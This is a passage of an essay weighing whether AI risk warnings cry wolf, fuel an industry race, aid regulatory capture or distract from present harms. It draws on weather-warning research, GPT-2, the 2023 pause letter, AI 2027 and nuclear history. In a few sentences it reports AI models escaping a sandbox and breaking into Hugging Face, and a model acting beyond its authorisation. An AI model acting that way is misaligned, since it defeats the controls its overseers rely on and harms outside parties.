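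A larger survey found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states and matched their answers to county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms.

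But the false-alarm ratio in these counties averaged about 88%, and roughly 30% of the participants lived where every recorded warning had been false. The survey therefore can't show much about what happens when false alarms are rare. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods also found little or no cry-wolf effect, and most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane will evacuate again.

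US forecasters have reduced false alarms anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that cutting false alarms had merit. But his estimates with Sutter suggest that forecasters can't save lives by trading false alarms for missed tornadoes, or the reverse. Lim and colleagues also cite research by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

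### A game about icy roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) looked for the effect in a laboratory, where they could control the number of false alarms. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Students ran a simulated road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

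A computer program advised the students each night. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program recommended salt, and he showed some students the probability of a freeze as well. The analysis covered 354 students. The costs below are averages per night, calculated from the odds of a freeze so that luck doesn't affect them:

| Program recommended salt from | Recommendations that were false alarms | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
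|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a freeze | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who used the 10% program without seeing the probabilities spent as much as students who got no advice, although they could have cut their costs to about $963 by following it. So false alarms put people off good advice. But a small reduction in false alarms, from 64% to 60%, made no statistically significant difference to costs, trust or how closely students followed the advice. Showing the probability saved about $59 a night at the 20% threshold and made students more likely to follow the advice.

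Fewer false alarms weren't always better, either. Students followed the 40% program less closely than the 20% and 30% programs, and LeClerc suspects this was partly because it missed some freezes.

LeClerc's earlier experiments suggest that adding a probability to a warning about AI may not always help. When the chance of a freeze was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice. A low probability can make a serious risk seem safe to ignore, and estimates of catastrophic risk are often low.

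### The charge that every panic was wrong

James Lewis makes the broadest charge against AI warnings in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He calls the idea that AI threatens humanity nonsense, and the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time.

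The pundit is a strange example, because a pandemic began within months. Lewis counts 7 million deaths from Covid-19, which is roughly the number governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. A country that had prepared for tens of millions of deaths would have been much better off than one that had dismissed the warning.

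Lewis also lists only warnings that did not come true. Engineers and journalists warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and in 2005 Katrina did. People may have prevented other disasters by heeding warnings. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, so the quiet New Year's Day in 2000 doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. But countries that did much less also had few problems, so some of that work was probably unnecessary.

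Comparing what people said about AI with what happened afterwards is a better test than listing old panics, because we would learn little about AI from even a fair list.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. People often remember this as OpenAI calling the model too dangerous to release. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, but it did not mention a catastrophe. It called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

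In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported many language researchers' complaint that OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to generate media hype.

In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time while partner institutions studied the risks. The full model came out in November. By then, outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

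OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself was a mild false alarm. The company was so open about its doubts that it is hard to call the warning alarmism. Its warning about the technology was right, since scammers and propagandists now use GPT-2's successors for much of the misuse OpenAI listed.

Delaying the full version of GPT-2 did very little harm, because researchers waited only nine months for one model. The damage to trust was probably greater, since people still bring up GPT-2 when they want to dismiss a new warning. Much of that damage comes from a claim that OpenAI's announcement didn't make.

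### The 2023 pause letter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people signed it. The labs carried on and have since released much stronger models without a catastrophe, and critics treat the letter as a failed prediction.

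But the signatories didn't predict a disaster by any date. They wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks" and that labs were in an "out-of-control race". The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that it wasn't asking for a halt to all AI research or for companies to withdraw existing products.

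The letter did make a claim about timing. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and replied, "That point is now." Anyone who demands a costly pause implies that the risk is already large enough to justify it, so saying that a demand for regulation isn't a prediction doesn't fully defend the letter.

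The risk needn't have been very large to justify the pause, though. If the pause would have done a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe, it was worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Three and a half years without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk that small, but they are evidence against any prediction made in 2023 that the next generation of models would probably be disastrous.

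Problems with the models of 2026 don't show that the world needed a pause in 2023. Some of the signatories may still feel vindicated, since in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and their chief executives called for pacing.

Some policy proposals from the same year have held up less well. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, put models trained with as little as 10²³ computing operations in a class that could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The threshold was part of a proposal for regulation, not a forecast, but it was far too low.

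### AI 2027 and other forecasts with dates

*AI 2027* is the best-known warning with a timetable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In their scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone around 2030.

None of those dates has arrived, so the scenario hasn't failed. In early 2026, however, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had forecast. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive about a year late, in early 2028.

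AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely single year, and its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Readers who remember only the title may still call it a false alarm on 1 January 2028.

The clearest failed forecast is much older and concerns a different technology. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. He was about 20 at the time and later disowned much of his early writing. He has since mostly refused to say when dangerous AI will arrive, so critics have few of his forecasts to check.

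When AI safety advocates are accused of crying wolf, their defenders reply that the accusers rarely cite a specific prediction that failed. This record mostly supports the defenders, because the prominent warnings made modest claims, gave no date, or gave a date that is still in the future. Some defenders also say the accusation will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

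But a warning without a date can't build much trust either. Students in the road-salting game found out after each decision whether there had been a freeze, so they could learn how good the advice was. Nobody gets that feedback from a claim that AI might kill everyone someday. AI safety advocates would have a stronger reply if more of them had published probabilities for smaller, nearer-term events that others could check.

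### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Years of warnings about AI do not seem to have stopped the public from paying attention to new ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in 48 hours.

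Sharma's audience was smaller than Leike's, so in the spring of 2026 it could have looked as if people were losing interest. Seven months later, Coxon's audience was about 100 times the size of Sharma's.

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also backed Coxon publicly and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

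This is good evidence that earlier warnings hadn't exhausted public attention. They may still have reduced it, because nobody knows how large Coxon's audience would have been without them. He was also a new voice with no failed predictions of his own, and many who read his post may never have heard of Leike or Sharma.

Much else had changed by September. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which made loss of control easier to imagine. The public had also turned against data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices. He thinks this left people more receptive to bad news about AI.

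He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, and chance can start them. Coxon's 100 million views therefore don't make his warning more credible than Sharma's, and they don't show how many people believed it.

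Polls on data centres can't show whether warnings that don't come true weaken later ones, because a person can object to a higher electricity bill without believing that AI will kill anyone. More relevant surveys by Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. That doesn't look like fatigue, but people may have been thinking about jobs or deepfakes, and the question doesn't measure whether earlier warnings had made them more sceptical of new ones.

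To measure a cry-wolf effect for AI, researchers would need to know which warnings a person had heard, whether she thought they had failed, and how she responded to the next one. Tornado researchers can compare counties with different false-alarm rates, but AI warnings spread everywhere at once, so no such comparison is available. An experiment could get around this by telling a random half of the participants about the warnings over GPT-2 and in the pause letter, then giving everyone the same new warning. It would still be hard to run on the officials and executives who can delay a model. There are perhaps a few hundred of them, and their trust may matter more than everyone else's.

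## What harm can a warning do when it is believed?

Some people who took early warnings about AI most seriously responded by starting AI companies. Critics of AI safety advocates think this response was typical. They argue that frightening claims about AI lead investors and governments to think AI is worth racing for, justify rules that protect large firms, and advertise the product.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

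Anyone who says that AI could end civilisation is also saying that it could be extraordinarily powerful. An investor or a general may be more interested in the power than the danger. According to ABC News, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for stronger safety rules, testified in 2026 that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", a claim that a start-up could also use to attract investors.

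Russell was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The case produced a lot of evidence about why the company exists. Musk told the jury that in 2015 he had worried that Google's co-founder Larry Page wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and Musk said this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described evidence that he and Sam Altman had agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

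Musk had reasons to tell the story this way: he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and runs a rival company. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), which leaves the history unsettled. But Altman has said similar things. He emailed Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI.

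Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that they hoped a careful developer could reduce the risk from the whole industry by publishing safety techniques and making responsible practices attractive to recruits and customers. Much of the early money also came from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, led the first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to AI safety, led the second.

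Without the fear, OpenAI probably wouldn't have existed, at least in a recognisable form. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told Bloomberg it was hard to overstate "how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. Founding a company in such an unfashionable field took an unusual motive. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have existed either. But Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medicine, so he might have built AI somewhere else.

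Someone would have built large language models eventually, even without this fear. Google already had the money, computers and researchers, and in 2017 its staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two companies probably made the models arrive sooner, though nobody can say by how many years. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from building advanced AI first, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and sped up their own work in response.

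Amodei admits part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to pull others towards better safety, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also induces its rivals to race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think getting every company to match them is worth reaching superintelligence sooner.

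### Gary Marcus's own goal

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks people who announced that AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich on promises they hadn't kept, and convinced the White House that the nation's survival depended on language models. His main example is Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. When Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control, Hegseth sought a contract with Altman instead. Marcus suspects that the hype had made officials eager to have the technology, and he fears that they will use unreliable AI in war.

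The chain of causes is plausible but hard to test. Marcus says only that hype "perhaps in part" explains Hegseth's aggression. The Pentagon had funded AI research for decades, and companies with products to sell were also telling it that AI was powerful. Officials could have reached the same conclusion by using the software.

Marcus's case also assumes that the warnings greatly exaggerated what AI could do. That is harder to defend after a year in which OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into another company. If AI is powerful, governments would have wanted it eventually, with or without warnings. Warnings probably do most to start a race when governments have little other evidence of what a technology can do, as with Einstein's letter in 1939 or AI in 2015. By 2026, governments could also judge AI by products that hundreds of millions of people had tried.

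### Who gains from slowing down?

Even a true warning can lead to a law that mainly protects the largest firms. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $65 billion in August 2026, would spend roughly 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025. He predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval, as drivers do at America's vehicle-licensing offices (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026). Marc Andreessen claims that Biden officials had already told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" (quoted in PJ Media, *The AI 'Pause' Might Not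 Be What You Think it Is*, 2026).

Chinese state media made a similar charge after Amodei's September essay. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the leading American firms wanted "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper noted that the essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for a huge stock-market listing became public. It also cited Anthropic's computing deals, including more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, as evidence that the company wasn't slowing down.

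The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the most detailed case that safety measures could help AI companies form a cartel. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety together. The magazine compares this with the 1930s, when the president of General Electric proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. It also draws a comparison with railways that lobbied for published rates because these exposed cartel members that secretly cut prices. Evaluators inside every AI company could expose cheating in the same way. They might also lack independence, because Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

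I think the argument about costs is the strongest part of this case. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on training just to keep up with each other. If both halve their spending, neither falls behind the other and each saves $10 billion. They would gain from this agreement even if AI were perfectly safe, though most discussions of pacing treat it as a sacrifice. An outsider would learn more about their motives from what they did with the savings than from the reasons they gave.

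The accusers have interests too. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology companies, and Chinese developers compete with the American firms that Global Times criticises. If having an interest were enough to discredit a claim, we would have to reject both the warning and the charge against it.

### Telling capture from sincerity

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted less competition. The law was the same either way, so examining a proposed rule is more useful than guessing at its supporters' motives.

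In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, and for a government power to block or reverse their release. These rules would bind his own company, since Anthropic's models would be among the first to face them. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that complying with AI rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. In September, Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability.

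But a rule can bind everyone and still help the firm that proposed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because Amodei wants to make rivals adopt tests and audits Anthropic already has. Anthropic would then pay little extra, while a competitor would have to set up the tests and audits from scratch.

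It also matters which companies the rules burden. Amodei says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and many of the laws it has supported exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs. This is a good answer to my example of the start-up, which would be exempt. It is a weaker answer for companies just behind the leaders, which are large enough to be regulated and close enough to threaten the leaders' position.

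Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have the most to fear from regulation. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, so a regulator who might need to reverse a release would have reason to refuse an open one from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generics. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks. Whether rules can do both depends on details such as the threshold at which they apply and what a developer has to prove.

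Delays are expensive for the leaders as well. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. A company that is delayed alone loses part of this most profitable period, but if the regulator delays every rival equally, the period only starts later. A company that cares about safety and one that cares only about money would therefore both ask for rules that cover everyone, so we can't infer a company's motive from that request.

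A company's motives are easier to judge from what it gives up voluntarily. In September, Sacks told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" without waiting for a law, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

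Sacks answered that the capture "could not be more obvious", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with the test he had set, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company this large. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Sacks added that Amodei's lobbyists were asking for something different from what his essays propose. If true, that would be much better evidence of capture than the timing of a stock-market listing, and people could check it by comparing the essays with the bills that Anthropic supports.

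Companies have already faced a few tests of this kind. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have made frontier developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The following year, Anthropic supported California's weaker transparency law. Anthropic's record is consistent with wanting regulation but preferring rules it finds acceptable.

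Finally, many people who warn about AI don't stand to gain from protecting Anthropic. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines and the difficulty of controlling them. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which frontier companies are trying to build.

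Almost everyone who warns about AI has something to gain. Researchers get grants, politicians get attention, and nonprofits raise money from frightened donors. But these people gain in different ways and want different laws, so a plan to protect Anthropic's profits can't explain all of their warnings, though they could all still be wrong about AI.

### Does fear sell AI?

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Even the nuclear industry, Kayser-Bril writes, always played down its accidents. He argues that AI executives did something new by talking up a hypothetical catastrophe, which made the harms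 that politicians were then trying to regulate look small and made the companies seem like the only ones able to control their technology.

Some good evidence supports the charge of insincerity. Musk incorporated xAI the same month he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and neither he nor any other executive who signed it followed its plan. OpenAI's leaders also warned publicly about extinction in 2023 while the company lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, as TIME reported that June.

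There is no record of a plan, however. Historians can describe the tobacco industry's strategy in detail because lawsuits forced it to release internal documents. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives are less likely to have met in secret than to have each noticed that the story worked. If there was a strategy, it also had the odd result of contributing to new regulation. Lawmakers included extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act partly because of the risks that executives had been describing.

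Whether a warning works as advertising depends on its content. The claim that a model is too good at hacking to be released makes the product sound impressive, but the claim that it ignores its instructions does not. Sacks himself observes that the market punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorised ways, so OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stay within its authorisation is poor advertising.

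A single essay can contain both kinds of claim. In his November essay on slowing AI down, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day. The essay had persuaded some investors that Claude could replace other companies' software.

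Fear also costs the industry money. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres, according to Kahn. Amodei thinks the real problem is that people don't trust the companies. Baker's complaint is compatible with the charge that the warnings are marketing, since a warning could win customers for Anthropic while the whole industry bears the cost. But if Baker is right, fear is a strange strategy for a company that needs as many data centres as Anthropic does.

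### Control or distribution

Restrictions can do harm even when nobody designs them for profit. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak places AI policies on a spectrum from control to distribution. Control means limiting who can use or download advanced models and who can read the research behind them. Distribution means spreading models widely and making companies and governments more open. Fear of bioterrorism is a reason for control, while fear that a few people will seize power is a reason for distribution.

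The two conflict because a restriction applies to defenders and watchdogs as well as attackers. If only the government and a hundred approved companies can use the best AI, terrorists lose access, but so do courts, journalists and opposition parties. Barak worries about a government that replaces its officials with AI systems that would never leak or resign over an improper order. He thinks the people overseeing such a government would need strong AI of their own.

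Suppose that releasing a model widely carries a 3% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 1% chance that a small group takes lasting control. Restricting the model cuts the chance of misuse to 1% but raises the chance of a takeover. If the chance of a takeover rises to 2%, the combined risk falls from about 4% to 3%, so the restriction is worthwhile. If it rises to 5%, the combined risk rises to about 6%, so the restriction does harm. An official who considers only misuse would approve the restriction in both cases.

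Two incidents from 2026 show smaller versions of the problem. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the British government began assessing how losing access to such models would harm the country, according to Kahn. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because its guardrails blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. Instead they used GLM, an open Chinese model, according to The American Conservative.

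A pause could also entrench the current leaders in AI. Barak compares it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave special status to countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. He thinks the treaty was worthwhile despite this, but AI has many more peaceful uses than a bomb. Checking compliance with a pause might also require very intrusive inspections, which would give somebody a lot of power. He still wants a verified pause to remain an option.

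To prevent misuse, Barak prefers monitoring users to excluding them. A North Korean intelligence officer may as well try an American model if he expects only a refusal, but he has a reason to stay away if he expects it to expose his plan. Barak also argues that if a company trusts its safeguards enough to let a model help train its successor, it should be able to make the model safe for the public. I find this less convincing, because a company can watch a few hundred employees more closely than a billion strangers, some of whom are trying to break the safeguards. Barak accepts that the two settings differ, but he thinks dangerous failures are easier to miss when a model is used only inside the company. He also works at OpenAI, which makes its money from wide access.

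According to Sacks, Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answers, in a post archived by The Code, that fair institutions can spread power out, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. That defence works only if the regulator is independent of both the companies and the president.

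### Three Mile Island

People who fear an overreaction to AI often mention nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray. A presidential commission concluded that the accident's main health effect was mental stress. After the accident, the regulator suspended new licences for a time and imposed many new requirements. Reactors still under construction in 1979 took much longer to build and cost much more.

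The best evidence that this caution hurt people comes from the Tennessee Valley. Severnini (2017), in *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health*, studied two large nuclear plants that shut in 1985 after the regulator stepped up its inspections. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, air pollution rose near them, and babies born in the most affected counties weighed less. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. If they are even roughly right, abandoning a safe reactor could easily do more harm than the accident at Three Mile Island did.

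But the American nuclear industry was in trouble before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs were already rising steeply for reactors completed before 1979. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour, although safety rules can add to these too.

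Some of the new caution was justified. The presidential commission found serious failings in how the industry trained its operators and how the government regulated it. The Tennessee Valley plants had safety problems, so leaving them running would have carried some risk. After the accident, the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Better-run plants are usually both safer and more productive, and American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s.

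Fear after Three Mile Island probably made nuclear power more expensive and caused some deaths from coal smoke, but most of the collapse in new orders had other causes. How much harm the fear did depended on what replaced the reactors that weren't built. The harm from restricting an AI model likewise depends on what its users do instead. They might switch to an older model, do without AI, or download an open model with no safeguards.

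## Do present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risk, or the reverse?

Someone who takes a warning about catastrophe seriously may have less time or money for the harms AI already causes. Many people who work on discrimination and surveillance think this has happened across AI governance. Some people who fear extinction think the opposite, that work on visible harms takes up effort that should go into preventing a disaster.

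### The two accusations

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a fairly careful version of the complaint that extinction gets too much attention, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the watchdog AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention and money when today's models already need governing. They think this suits AI companies because worrying about extinction costs a company nothing, since its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company can point to its safety research as proof that it is responsible and avoid answering for a chatbot that manipulates its users' emotions.

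Loi and colleagues also blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If 10 trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, about 12 times the number of people alive today. By that measure, no case of discrimination matters as much. They conclude that work on present and future harms can't really complement each other while one side uses a method that always puts extinction first.

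But the arithmetic only compares the sizes of the two problems. To decide where the next dollar should go, a funder also needs to know how much difference it would make to each. A grant to prevent extinction is worth nothing if it doesn't reduce the risk, no matter how many future lives are at stake.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* that machines with unlimited intelligence and a will of their own are a myth, so debates about governing them distract policymakers from real problems. If he is right, effort spent on governing superintelligence is wasted even when it takes nothing from other work.

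*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the opposite complaint, made by people who fear losing control of AI. They say that AI's abilities are growing unpredictably, that nobody has a method for making sure its goals fit ours, and that their critics dismiss the danger without sound arguments. They worry that working only on algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

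### What crowding out requires

One problem crowds out the other only if the other loses attention, so an unequal split between them isn't enough to show crowding out. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI's harms in one year, all on present harms, and 150 the next year, 40 of them on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 100% to 73%, but the number of stories on them has risen from 100 to 110.

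For one problem to crowd out the other, both must also compete for the same limited attention. If a parliamentary committee adds four hearings on frontier AI and drops four on facial recognition, the crowding out is complete. If it drops four on fisheries instead, facial recognition loses no hearings.

A person can become more worried about two risks at once, but front-page space, hearing time and money are limited, and whatever is given to one risk is unavailable for the other. The question therefore needs separate evidence for public concern, news coverage, legislators' time, and money and staff.

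Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. Its supporters claim that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
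- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Supporters infer from these effects that talk of extinction distracts from harms today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether the effect would distract anyone. They find little support for most of the claims. For example, executives had political influence long before this debate.

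They are too quick to dismiss the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. They see no evidence for it, but Altman has said that Yudkowsky's warnings were critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Their objection to the next step in the argument is stronger, since more money for AI needn't mean less for dealing with its present harms.

Much of their case also rests on examples. Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so companies still respond to present harms. But we can't tell from this how much more they would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the analysis isn't neutral.

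### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

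The existential headlines worked as one would expect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If worry about AI were a fixed quantity, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
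|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

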